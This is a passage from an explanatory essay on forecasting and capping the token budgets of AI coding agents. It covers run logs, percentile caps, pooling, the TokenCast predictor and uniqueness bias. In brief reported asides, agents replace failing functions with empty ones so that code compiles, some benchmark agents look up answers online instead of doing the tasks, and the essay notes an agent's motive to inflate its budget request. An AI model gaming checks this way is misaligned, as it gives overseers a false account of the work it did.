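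The April evidence could more easily justify a trial than a forecast. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then had agents translate three files and review the results before starting on the rest. Multiplying the cost of those three files by 483 would have given some idea of what a first draft would cost, but it would have left out problems that arose only at full scale. About two minutes into the full run, agents working in the same folder began to interfere with each other's changes. Later, when asked to make the code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. A trial misses such problems just as a building plan leaves out strikes and late deliveries. A series of caps, each released when the previous stage had produced working code, would have suited the port better than one cap set in April.

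People have begun to generalise from the finished port. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that Bun could now be in almost any language "in roughly a week or two". That reference class has only one member, and people are much more likely to hear about a success like this one than about ports that agents abandoned. Sumner also states at the top of his account that he works for the company that sells the model. Willison independently confirmed one part of the account by searching the Claude Code program on his own computer, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files, including Bun's. His check does not verify the cost or the claim that people would have needed a year.

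Hashimoto's claim is more plausible for Bun than for other programs, because Bun's tests would work just as well for a third language. If a program had few tests, or its tests were written in the language being replaced, the agents would have much less to check their work against. Eleven days would then be a poor forecast, even for a program with the same number of lines as Bun.

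## Building reference classes from logs of agent runs

Sumner's port of Bun had no close precedent, but most agent tasks are more ordinary. A company whose agents change programs every day soon has hundreds of finished runs. An estimator, a person or program that works out a budget independently of the agent, can build a reference class from these runs. The estimator stores the right facts about each run, corrects for misleading runs, sorts the runs into classes, and turns the chosen class into a cap. The arithmetic in the last step is easy, but the cap will be wrong if the log leaves out the runs that went badly.

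### What to store for each run

| Fact to store | Use in a forecast |
|---|---|
| Text of the request, and features of the task known before the start | Finding similar past tasks |
| Task identifier | Spotting repeated runs of one task |
| Model version, reasoning setting, harness version and tools | Separating set-ups that cost different amounts |
| The agent's own estimate | Calculating overrun ratios |
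| The cap in force, and any cap stated to the agent | Spotting runs that did not end by themselves |
| New input, cached input and output tokens, separately | Working out the bill at current prices |
| Start and end times | Forecasting clock time |
| Outcome: solved, failed, abandoned or stopped at the cap | Separating the cost of an attempt from the cost of a success |

Task features must be ones that someone could have recorded before the run. Twelve runs in the payments logs altered stored data. If someone labeled them after reading the finished changes, the class includes tasks that unexpectedly turned into data conversions and leaves out tasks that looked like conversions but proved simpler. We know only that the new task will probably alter stored data, so it belongs with past tasks that looked that way at the start. Their average could be well below 2.8 million tokens.

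A single token total can also badly overstate how much computing a run needed, because it counts cached input again on every request. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a successful run of 153 requests in which the input counted on each request rose to 164,000 tokens. The computer only had to process what the last tool had returned, a median of 2,900 tokens, because it had cached the rest.

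Some token counts are missing. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can match results published in Nature-family journals, found incomplete output counts for other companies' models running in Claude Code. It estimated those counts from the length of the text, at four characters per token. It also could not recover some surcharges from the logs. An estimator should mark such figures as estimates, or a change in counting method will look like a change in what tasks cost.

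### Runs that distort the record

When a cap stops a run, the log shows only the minimum number of tokens the task needed. Suppose the payments company had 50 runs that a cap stopped at 2.0 million tokens, in addition to its 200 completed runs, 50 of which used more than 2.0 million. Leaving out the stopped runs gives the earlier 80th percentile of 2.2 million. Treating 2.0 million as their final usage lowers it to 2.0 million. A cap set there would stop more runs, which would lower the next estimate again.

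The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, correctly accounts for runs stopped at a cap. Of the 250 runs, 100 (40%) needed more than 2.0 million tokens. Only 20% of runs exceed the 80th percentile, so it is the point by which half of those 100 would have finished. The method estimates that point from the 50 runs that continued past 2.0 million. If their token counts are evenly spread between the known percentiles, half of them had finished by about 2.8 million, which is the corrected 80th percentile. This assumes that the stopped runs would have continued like the others. If many were stuck in a loop, they might never have finished at any cap.

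Caps can also make tasks that a model can do look impossible in the logs. In the power-electronics tests, a model called Flash-Next passed only 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks with a cap of 115,000 output tokens, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. When the researchers doubled the enforced cap on two of the tasks but left the old figure in the instructions, the model passed 4 of 4 runs, up from 1 of 8.

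Failed runs need their own figures too. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, successes cost *m*ₛ on average and failures cost *m*ᶠ, then retrying until one succeeds costs on average

*m*ₛ + *m*ᶠ(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If a successful attempt uses 1.5 million tokens, a failed one uses 2.5 million and 80% of attempts succeed, a finished task uses about 2.1 million tokens on average, counting failed attempts. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic when the agent can't do some of the tasks. Bai and colleagues found that 100 of their 500 problems weren't solved by any model, and retrying those would only have used more tokens.

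Successful runs can be misleading as well. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) read the logs of agents taking standard tests, with help from a language model. Some agents had found the answers online instead of doing the task, so the cost of those runs is a poor guide to the cost of the work.

Repeated runs of one task make a class look larger than it is. Suppose the twelve data-altering runs were really three tasks attempted four times each. If ρ is the share of the variation in cost that comes from differences between tasks, *n* runs with *m* attempts per task are worth about

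*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs when the estimator works out an average. With ρ at 0.7, twelve runs are worth about four.

Old records go out of date when the model or harness changes. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 on the same problems. The models ranked similarly in token use on problems that all of them solved and on problems that none did. An estimator might therefore rerun some old tasks on a new model and scale the old costs by the ratio of new to old costs on those tasks. But a ratio measured in one harness may not hold in another. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) showed this in *TokenCast* by running six models on the same 144 SWE-bench Verified problems in two harnesses.

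| Median tokens per run | DeepSeek Harness | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 245,000 | 315,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258,000 | 471,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 334,000 | 254,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 281,000 | 337,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 526,000 | 212,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 509,000 | 620,000 |

Moving to OpenHands raised GPT-5.4's median token use by 28% and cut Qwen's by 60%. The harnesses also ran on different operating systems, which may explain part of the difference. No single correction for the harness would work, so the estimator has to treat each pairing of model and harness as a separate set-up. Settings also affect token use. When Ouyang and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning on 69 of the problems, its median fell from 273,000 tokens to 238,000.

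A model can also change without anyone at the company changing it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that resellers may serve differently compressed versions under one name. Rerunning a few fixed tasks every month would reveal such a change before it made much of the record unreliable.

### Three ways to group runs

*Fixed categories* are the simplest option. Someone decides in advance to group runs that share a model, a harness and a type of task, such as "changes stored data". Anyone can list the runs in a category and dispute whether one belongs. But categories exclude similar runs that narrowly miss their conditions, and each added condition leaves fewer runs.

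*Nearest neighbours* avoid the edges by building a class around the new task. Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield described this method for software projects in 1997, under the name estimation by analogy. The estimator describes every task with numbers, such as the length of the request or the size of the program, and measures how far each past task lies from the new one:

distance = √( Σ ((*x*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)/*s*ⱼ)² ).

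Here *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ are the values of feature *j* for the two tasks, and *s*ⱼ is that feature's standard deviation, which keeps features with large values from dominating. The closest five or ten tasks become the reference class. An irrelevant feature counts as much as a relevant one unless the estimator gives it less weight. For example, if the log includes the day of the week, two tasks run on a Tuesday will look more alike than they should.

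*Trained predictors* learn from the log which features predict cost. A decision tree, for example, splits the runs by whichever yes-or-no question best separates cheap runs from expensive ones, then splits each part again. The runs at the end of each branch form a reference class that nobody had to define. More accurate predictors add up the outputs of many such trees, but their forecasts don't come from a single list of past runs that someone could inspect.

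### From a class to a cap

Once the estimator has a class, someone has to decide what share of its runs the cap should cover. Let *u* be the loss for each token by which a cap falls short of what a run needed, and *o* the loss for each token of excess allowance. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of runs that need no more than *c* tokens. Raising the cap by one token saves *u* on the runs that need more and loses *o* on the rest, so it is worthwhile until

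*u*(1 − *F*(*c*)) = *o* · *F*(*c*), which gives *F*(*c*) = *u*/(*u* + *o*).

If setting the cap too low is four times as bad as setting it too high, the right cap for the 200 payments runs is the 80th percentile, or 2.2 million tokens. If it is nine times as bad, the right cap is the 90th percentile, or 3.0 million.

Choosing *o* is difficult because an agent that finishes early leaves the rest of its allowance unspent. The excess costs nothing unless it keeps money from another task or encourages the agent to use more. The main danger of a high cap is that a stuck run can keep spending until it reaches the cap. The cost of stopping short isn't a fixed amount per token either, since a run stopped just before the end may lose all its work.

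It can be easier to choose a cap by comparing the extra tokens a higher one would use with the number of additional tasks that would finish. Forty of the 200 runs needed more than 2.2 million tokens, and raising the cap from that level to 3.0 million lets 20 of them finish. If those 20 need 0.4 million extra tokens on average, and the other 20 use the full extra 0.8 million before stopping, the higher cap adds 24 million tokens, or 1.2 million per additional finished task. If another 20 runs were stuck in loops and also used the full extra 0.8 million, the figure would be 2.0 million. Whoever sets the cap can compare that with the value of a finished change.

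Percentiles from small classes need a correction. Suppose the new run is *exchangeable* with the *n* past runs, meaning that it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking from cheapest to most expensive. The chance that it costs no more than the *k*th cheapest past run is then at least *k*/(*n* + 1). For 90% coverage, *k* must be 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up.

| Past runs | Run that sets the 90% limit | Limit in the payments example |
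|---|---|---|
| 200 | 181st smallest | About 3.0 million tokens |
| 12 | The largest | 4.6 million tokens |
| 8 or fewer | None | No finite limit |

This is a simple case of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods whose coverage guarantee does not depend on the shape of the distribution. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of twelve runs that the log might have contained. There is a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that all twelve runs fall below the true 90th percentile, in which case a cap at the largest covers less than 90% of new runs.

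The guarantee also applies only to the class as a whole, not to each kind of task in it. Suppose five of the twelve data-altering runs used more than 3.0 million tokens. A cap of 3.0 million still covers 90% of the 200 runs, but it would have stopped 42% of the data-altering ones and only 8% of the others. A company that checked only the overall figure would not notice how many of its data-altering runs were stopped before they finished.

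No formula removes this problem entirely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about how outcomes are distributed. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) adds that when features vary continuously, as the length of a request nearly does, any method that gave one would have to produce a range too wide to be useful. An estimator can still guarantee coverage separately for a few groups chosen in advance. Each group needs at least nine runs for a 90% limit, so 200 runs could support at most 22 groups.

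Pooling gives the narrow class's average a weight of

*w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*),

and gives the broad average the rest. With *n* = 12 and *k* = 20, the weight is 0.375, and the pooled average for the payments task is 0.375 × 2.8 + 0.625 × 1.5, or about 2.0 million tokens.

The right *k* for a log is the variance of token use within a kind of task divided by the variance of the true averages between kinds. If token use within a kind has a standard deviation of 1.0 million, *k* = 20 is right when the averages of different kinds typically lie about 0.22 million from the overall average. The data-altering runs lie 1.3 million above it, so 20 looks too high for these logs. If the typical distance were 0.5 million, *k* would be 4 and the pooled average would be about 2.5 million.

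The pooled averages still have to be converted into caps. In the full class, the 80th percentile is 1.47 times the mean (2.2 ÷ 1.5). If data-altering runs have the same proportional spread, the two pooled averages give caps of about 2.9 and 3.6 million tokens. Pooling helps even more with the two earlier runs that changed dates. With *k* = 4, an estimator could give those two runs a third of the weight and the twelve data-altering runs the rest, instead of ignoring the two or relying on them alone.

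### Testing a class before using it

An estimator can compare class definitions by forecasting runs whose costs are already known. For the payments logs, that could mean setting aside the newest 50 runs, working out caps for them from the older 150 under each definition, and scoring every cap as

*u* × shortfall + *o* × excess.

With *u* = 4 and *o* = 1, a run that needed 2.6 million tokens adds 1.6 million to the score of a 2.2 million cap and 0.4 million to that of a 3.0 million cap. The definition with the lowest total is the best one for those losses. The estimator should also count how many runs exceeded their caps, overall and for each kind of task.

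All runs of one task have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the estimator forecasts a task's fourth attempt from its first three, which is much easier than forecasting a new task. Using the newest runs as the test set also shows whether old records still apply.

Small logs limit what such a test can show. If only three of the 50 newest runs altered stored data, that is too few to settle whether those tasks need their own class. And someone who tries 30 definitions will find one that scores well by luck, so they should test the best-scoring one again on runs they didn't use to choose it.

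### TokenCast

Ouyang and colleagues carried out a large test of this kind. Their 11,712 runs are limited as a reference class because they cover only 240 tasks. Six models attempted each task several times in both harnesses. SWE-bench Verified supplied 144 of the tasks, and the rest came from three suites of 32 tasks each: questions that need a search engine, exam questions, and questions about long documents.

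TokenCast was trained and tested on tasks split into five groups, with all runs of a task kept in the same group. In each round, two groups were used to train the predictor, one to tune its settings, one to set the width of its ranges and one to test it. Each predictor therefore learned from about 58 SWE-bench problems. Before a run starts, TokenCast has only the text of the task, any difficulty label and the set-up. It adds together the outputs of many decision trees and does not ask a language model for an estimate.

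The simplest alternative forecast was the past median, which is the median cost of the training tasks from the same suite on the same model. Another was the agent's own forecast, made after inspecting the files, as in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. The table gives the average size of the error for forecasts made before the run began.

| Average error on SWE-bench Verified (tokens) | Past median | Agent's own forecast | TokenCast |
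|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179,000 | 152,000 | 144,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171,000 | 139,000 | 151,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193,000 | 164,000 | 158,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232,000 | 195,000 | 213,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284,000 | 221,000 | 192,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302,000 | 265,000 | 272,000 |

GPT-5.4's runs averaged 476,000 tokens, so even TokenCast's forecasts were typically off by 30%. TokenCast had a 20% advantage over the median of past runs and a 5% advantage over the agent's own forecast.

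The agents' own forecasts, an inside view, were more accurate than the past median, a broad reference class, for all six models in all four suites. The median doesn't account for how tasks differ, so a forecaster who can even roughly tell a large job from a small one has an advantage. The agents were also told in their instructions that re-reading earlier text counts as new input, which may have helped. The median apparently mixed runs from both harnesses, although Qwen's typical cost in one was less than half its cost in the other. A separate reference class for each harness might have been more accurate.

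TokenCast also beat the past median in all 24 comparisons, but it beat the agent's own forecast in only 11. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with the best of four rivals in each case, and its forecasts before the run had the larger error in 15 of the 24. That standard is harsh because they identified the best rival only after seeing the results. Still, anyone setting a cap in advance would have gained little from using TokenCast instead of asking the agent, apart from saving the tokens the agent uses to make its forecast.

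For repeated GPT-5.4 runs, TokenCast's ranges, which were meant to contain 90% of outcomes, contained 82.0%, while the agent's own contained 52.7%. TokenCast's were about twice as wide because Ouyang and colleagues had widened them until they fitted a separate group of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues did not adjust the agent's ranges in the same way, so part of the gap comes from that adjustment rather than from better knowledge of the tasks.

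Most of TokenCast's advantage appears once a run is under way. After each model call it forecasts the remaining tokens, and for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench its average error was 80,000, against 130,000 for the past median and 126,000 for the agent. Across all suites and models, its error at this stage was 27.8% below that of the best rival, and it was never the less accurate one. (The 14.5% average improvement in the abstract also includes forecasts of single model calls, which matter less for a budget.)

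The method explicitly counts the tokens that model calls re-read. If a stretch of work starts with *L* tokens of context and takes *n* model calls, it uses *nL* + *b* tokens, where *b* covers everything the calls write and add. If the stretch lengthens the context by *g* tokens, every later call has to read those too, so a following stretch of *n*′ calls uses *n*′*g* more tokens.

In one run, Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long document. It wrote its answer in the first call but failed to save it because a file of that name already existed, which an estimator could not have predicted from the question. Fixing this took five more calls, each of which reread the whole document, and the run used 6 × 129,714 + 9,181 = 787,465 tokens in total. TokenCast had forecast 526,000 tokens before the start and raised its forecast to 835,000 after the failed save.

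Ouyang and colleagues also replayed 288 GPT-5.4 runs to see whether the forecasts could save tokens. Their program stopped a run as soon as its forecast total exceeded the budget. On average over seven budgets, this used 21.3% fewer tokens than waiting for runs to reach the cap, and just as many runs finished. The saving was 34.6% at the tightest budget, but 12.3% at the 80th percentile and 7.8% at the 90th, because fewer runs would have reached those caps. A run can finish without solving the problem. GPT-5.4 solved only about 40% of the SWE-bench problems, so most of the token counts in this reference class come from failed attempts.

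### Moving to new tasks and models

A predictor trained on one kind of work does not transfer well to another. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by leaving out one kind of work at a time from the LiveClawBench logs, which cover ten kinds. With no examples of the new kind, TokenCast's error in forecasting the rest of a run was 1.47 times the agent's. The ratio fell to 0.91 with 10 example tasks and 0.85 with 20.

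TokenCast's forecasts before a run starts lost their advantage over a simple median when the harness changed. When Ouyang and colleagues trained TokenCast on one harness and tested it on the other, its error was 1.04 times that of the median of past runs on the second harness. Training it on the second harness lowered this ratio to 0.83. A company that changes its harness would therefore do better at first with the median of a few new runs than with a predictor trained on old ones. For a model that was new to the predictor, Ouyang and colleagues tested forecasts of single calls and output tokens, but not of a run's total cost before it starts.

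In the same system, a nearest-neighbour version barely improved on the past median. On SWE-bench with GPT-5.4, it had 0.97 times the median's error, averaged over the four kinds of forecast, while the version with decision trees had 0.69 times. The poor result may be due more to the features than to the use of analogies. The system described each task with up to 24,000 counts of words and letter sequences, most of them probably irrelevant to cost. An estimator who compared tasks on five well-chosen features might get a different result.

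A trial run of a task can predict its cost better than a description can. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examined how the cost of a coding task changes with the way someone specifies it. It used past tasks to estimate which specifications were relatively expensive, and one trial run of a new task to estimate how expensive that task was overall. With the trial run, predicted and actual costs had a correlation of 0.72, whereas the agents' own forecasts in Bai and colleagues' experiments reached at most 0.39. The trial uses tokens and may complete the task, so the method suits work that an agent will repeat, such as a weekly report, better than it suits the payments change.

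### Adding up components

A company with no logs might prefer to build an estimate from parts. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a model that adds the cost of tokens, the time people spend checking the agent's work, and the computers it runs on. For tokens, the estimator divides a project into pieces, such as writing a function or fixing a bug, and looks up a base figure for each piece in a table of ten types of work and three levels of complexity. Two factors then raise the figure. One covers retries:

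1 + (share of outputs rejected) × (extra attempts per rejection).

If reviewers reject 30% of outputs and each rejection takes 1.5 more attempts, the factor is 1.45. The other factor rises steadily through the project because later pieces carry more context.

This method starts as an inside view because it needs a plan that lists the pieces, but its table and factors are supposed to come from past runs, so it also needs a log. El-Ramly recommends at least three trial tasks for each of the 30 cells, or 90 tasks in total, and fewer if the company merges some of the types. Three runs give an average and a very rough idea of the spread. By the coverage rule above, the largest of three covers only 75% of new runs. Changing the agent's model, its instructions or the kind of work may require another round of trials.

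The table also has no row for planning or choosing tools, which happen between the listed pieces. El-Ramly points this out and suggests tracking such work separately. The total cost of a past run already includes this work.

El-Ramly states that nobody has yet validated the model against real project data. The paper leaves the model's constants as symbols for others to fill in, and its two worked examples use assumed figures. El-Ramly suggests 3 million input and 1 million output tokens per task as a rough starting point, but in Ouyang and colleagues' SWE-bench runs with GPT-5.4, 99% of tokens were input. Although El-Ramly's input figure leaves out some carried-over context, a company that started from these numbers could still greatly overestimate its spending on output tokens.

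Tokens may be the smaller expense. In the model's example of a simple change to a form, the tokens cost $0.38 and human review costs $6.51. In the complex example, the figures are $35.48 and $117.50. Even if the real amounts differ, a low token cap is a poor bargain if it saves a dollar but produces work that someone has to correct by hand. Logging reviewers' time would show whether this happens.

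### Public logs

An estimator with no logs of past runs can also use published ones. Kapoor and colleagues have released logs of 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs used about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, an average of about 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per run. Bai and colleagues have published the full records of their SWE-bench runs, and the LiveClawBench logs include token counts for each call.

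These averages would make a poor cap for the payments task because the payments runs used 1.5 million tokens on average, 13 times as many as the leaderboard runs. The leaderboard paper's models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are also now old. The paper's dollar figures use prices from September 2025, when a million input tokens cost $15 on Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. An estimator should apply current prices to the token counts.

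Public logs are more useful for questions about method, such as how much costs vary between repeated runs, or whether pooling predicts the cost of held-out tasks better than a narrow class does, though their coverage and detail vary. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), each benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers only two harnesses. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that each agent attempts five times, covers many more agents, but its leaderboard lacks the detail needed to work out what each run cost.

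## How much weight to give an agent that says its task is different

The payments agent asked for 4.0 million tokens and said that its task was unusual. This is an *exception claim*, an argument that a task does not belong to the reference class proposed for it. The estimator cannot assess the claim from the word "unusual" alone and should ask the agent why the task is unusual.

The agent might answer that the task alters stored data. The estimator can check this against the request and the program's files. If it is true, the estimator can move the task to the class of data-altering runs. The forecast then comes from the record of those runs, so the agent's opinion hardly affects it.

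The agent might instead say that the code looks hard. Nobody can check that before the run, but anyone with the logs can compare the agent's past estimates with what its runs used. The more accurate those estimates were, the more weight the new one deserves.

An agent might also say that nobody has ever done anything like its task. An estimator who finds a precedent can reject that claim. If there is no precedent, there are no past costs to forecast from, so it makes sense to pay for a small first stage and then estimate again.

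### Managers who call their project unique

Psychologists first used the term *uniqueness bias* for people's tendency to think themselves more unusual than they are, for example unusually healthy or clever. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, applied it to planners and managers who see their projects as one of a kind and so learn little from other projects. He later wrote that managers who see their IT projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers. He based this partly on Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), *Making-sense of the impact and importance of outliers in project management*, but gives neither the number of managers nor the size of the difference.

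In a later working paper, *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the leaders of 219 finished IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point on the scale was associated with an average of five more percentage points of cost overrun (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.7). A project rated 10 would therefore overrun by about 45 percentage points more than a project rated 1. The ratings had no significant relation to delays or benefits, though fewer projects had data on those.

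The ratings do little to predict any single project's overrun. The straight-line fit's reported p-value of 0.003 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, so the ratings account for about 5% of the variation in overruns.

The working paper also reports that the risk of an overrun of 76% or more rises from 1% for projects rated 1 to 37% for projects rated 10. The 37% is a model's prediction, and the paper's printed coefficients give about 30%. *The Uniqueness Trap*, a shorter version for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, presents the 37% as the share of projects rated 10 that actually overran by that much.

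A bigger problem is that managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended. Someone whose project has cost twice its budget has a reason to call it unique, much as Buehler's students blamed late work on one-off causes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but they think it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because managers also gave higher ratings to projects with complex processing, shifting requirements and many unknowns in the design. But those features could make a project both seem unique and cost more. In the main analysis, they had no additional effect once the rating was taken into account, though unknowns in the design did have a separate effect in a model in the paper's appendix.

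Taken at face value, the result is that projects managers called unique cost more relative to their estimates, which is no reason to ignore such claims. If the pattern also holds for claims made before a project starts, such a claim is a reason to budget more.

To check the claims themselves, the researchers compared the 59 projects rated 7 or higher with 6,219 others. They found that each of the 59 had a similar project in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a 10 to installing a standard warehouse package that his company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites, explaining that it was the first installation in the Czech Republic.

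One project of similar scope, started at the same time or earlier, was enough to count as a precedent. That project might still have been under way, with no final cost, and even a finished project would not by itself give a distribution of costs. So the managers were wrong to think that nobody had done anything similar, but some of them may have been right to expect an unusual cost.

### The A-Train

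Flyvbjerg's (2012) *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* describes forecasters who refused a comparison outright for the "A-Train," his pseudonym for a planned multibillion-dollar railway. The railway's sponsors had invited an investor to help fund it and to carry much of the risk that too few passengers would come, so the dispute was about demand, not cost.

The sponsors' forecaster, a large consultancy, predicted that the A-Train would carry 14.1 million passengers in its first year, with a 5% chance of falling short by 15% or more. Flyvbjerg compared this with 61 finished railways. On average, they had carried 59% of the passengers forecast for their first year, and 80% had fallen short by 15% or more. If the A-Train forecast was only as accurate as the average, the line would carry 8.3 million.

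The consultancy objected, without evidence, that private funding had made forecasts more accurate since the mid-1990s, and that projects like the A-Train have unique characteristics, so comparing them with others is wrong. Flyvbjerg could check the claim about private funding. Five privately funded railways in his data had carried 30% of their forecast passengers on average, compared with 62% for the 56 public ones. Five is a small sample, but these results suggest that privately funded forecasts were less accurate. The consultancy had produced two of those five forecasts, which were 6 and 2.75 times the actual number of passengers.

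Flyvbjerg did allow for differences when he had data on them. Part of the A-Train would serve an airport, and forecasts for four earlier airport lines had been 147% too high on average, compared with 69% for all 61 railways. He concluded that the A-Train would probably do worse than the average railway. The consultancy could fairly have replied that four lines were a very small sample, and that every difference on his list was a reason to expect fewer passengers.

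The investor decided not to take part. The line was still a plan when Flyvbjerg wrote, so the case does not show whose forecast was closer.

### When a difference matters

Flyvbjerg replied to the consultancy that railways can be physically unique and still statistically similar. He grants that infrastructure projects typically have some physical or local peculiarities. The spread of results among the 61 railways already includes the effects of such peculiarities, so another railway with its own should fall within that spread.

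This answer works well for the A-Train because the railways are similar in their forecasting errors. Flyvbjerg attributes those errors to optimism and to the incentives of people who want a project built, and a new route changes neither. To justify setting that record aside, a requester has to show that its *forecasting* is different, which is why the consultancy's own past forecasts were such damaging evidence.

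Likewise, if the payments program really is unusual, we have reason to doubt the cap of 2.2 million tokens, because it comes from what other code changes used. We should still expect the payments agent's estimates to run low, unless it estimates unusual tasks differently from ordinary ones.

Flyvbjerg's answer fails when the new case differs in a factor that affects the outcome but hardly varied among the past cases. People did all the earlier rewrites that an estimator could have compared with Bun, so the spread of their results could not include the effect of using agents. The 200 payments runs would have the same weakness if the new task ran in a different harness. Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecast from precedent may miss outcomes outside the range on record.

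If the feature did vary among past cases, the estimator can compare the costs of cases with and without it. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared 23 types of project in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* and found that IT projects carry more cost risk than the other 22. An estimator therefore has a good reason not to use projects in general as the reference class for an IT project. But if a thousand installations of the same software package are on record, the fact that a new one is the first in the Czech Republic is a poor reason to set them aside, unless their costs turn out to depend on the country.

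The estimator should also consider what the requester gains from claiming that its task is different. The consultancy used that claim to defend a forecast that made the project look better than the record did, while the payments agent is using it to ask for more than the record suggests. An agent has a motive to ask for more once its task is approved.

### Weighing a judgment nobody can check

If an agent says only that the task looks hard, its judgment deserves limited trust. Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on the person's opportunity to learn from it. Agents do badly on both counts, because token use varies a good deal even between repeated runs of one problem, and an agent in a fresh session does not know how its earlier estimates turned out. But its judgment still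 has some value, since the agents' own forecasts beat the median of past runs in Ouyang's experiments.

People tend to give too much weight to the judgment that a task is different. Kahneman and Tversky found in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people's predictions are as extreme as their impressions of a case, even when those impressions predict the outcome poorly. Someone who feels that a task is three times the usual size will forecast three times the usual cost.

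Kahneman and Tversky proposed correcting an intuitive estimate in five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the distribution of its outcomes, makes the intuitive estimate, assesses how well such estimates predict outcomes, and then moves the estimate towards the class average. The forecaster moves it all the way to the average if such estimates have no predictive value, and leaves it unchanged if they predict perfectly.

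For the payments task, the class average is 1.5 million tokens and the agent's estimate is 4.0 million. Bai and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.39 between an agent's forecasts and its token use. With that value, the corrected forecast is 1.5 + 0.39 × (4.0 − 1.5), or about 2.5 million.

This version assumes that the agent's estimates are right on average, but its past estimates averaged 1.1 million and its runs 1.5 million. An estimator with a log of past estimates can correct for that as well by using regression:

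*y* = *ȳ* + *b*(*x* − *x̄*), where *b* = *r* · *s*(*y*) ÷ *s*(*x*).

Here *x* is the new estimate, *x̄* is the average of past estimates, and *ȳ* is the average of past token use. The correlation between estimates and token use is *r*, and their standard deviations are *s*(*x*) and *s*(*y*). If the two standard deviations are equal, *b* is 0.39 and the forecast is 1.5 + 0.39 × (4.0 − 1.1), or about 2.6 million tokens. The agent's estimate is 2.9 million tokens above its average, which raises the forecast by 1.1 million.

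Estimates and costs often vary by different amounts. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, for example, forecasts of input tokens varied much less than actual use. If an agent rarely departs from its usual figure, a departure deserves more weight, and *b* is larger.

| Spread of costs ÷ spread of estimates | *b* | Forecast for a request of 4.0 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.1 million |
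| 1 | 0.39 | 2.6 million |
| 2 | 0.78 | 3.8 million |
| 3 | 1.17 | 4.9 million |

In the bottom row the forecast is higher than the request, even though the correlation is still only 0.39. That forecast is not reliable, because the line was fitted to ordinary requests and this one is far outside their range. If token use has a standard deviation of 1.1 million, the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of less than 0.4 million, so a request for 4.0 million is almost eight standard deviations above the agent's average. The estimator would do better to find out why the agent asked for so much more than usual.

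An estimator who has already reclassified the task must avoid counting the same feature twice. The twelve data-altering runs averaged 2.8 million tokens. Suppose the agent's estimates for those runs averaged 2.0 million. The forecast for the payments task would be 2.8 + 0.39 × (4.0 − 2.0), or about 3.6 million. Using the agent's overall average of 1.1 million instead would give 3.9 million, because both the class average and the agent's estimate already make some allowance for altering data. The correlation within the smaller class is probably also below 0.39, since part of the overall correlation can come from the agent simply telling data conversions from simple fixes.

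### Why logarithms suit token costs

A straight line fits token costs badly because they are skewed, so a few very expensive runs can dominate the averages, standard deviations and slope. The line also implies the same margin of error for every task, although costs vary more for expensive tasks.

Taking logarithms of both estimates and costs helps, because doubling then counts as the same distance at any size. The regression becomes

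forecast = typical cost × (estimate ÷ typical estimate)^*b*,

which has the same form as the earlier formula for a cap. The median cost of the 200 runs was 1.2 million tokens. Suppose the median of the agent's estimates was 1.0 million, and that the logarithms have a correlation of 0.39 and equal spreads. The forecast is 1.2 × 4.0^0.39, or about 2.1 million tokens.

That figure is a median, so half of such runs would need more. If the logarithms of token use follow a bell curve whose spread matches the logged median and mean, such a request would average about 2.5 million tokens. A cap of about 3.5 million would cover 80% of such runs, and a cap of about 4.5 million would cover 90%. The 4.0 million tokens the agent asked for would cover about 86%. So an estimator could cut the agent's figure by almost half when forecasting token use and still consider 4.0 million a reasonable cap.

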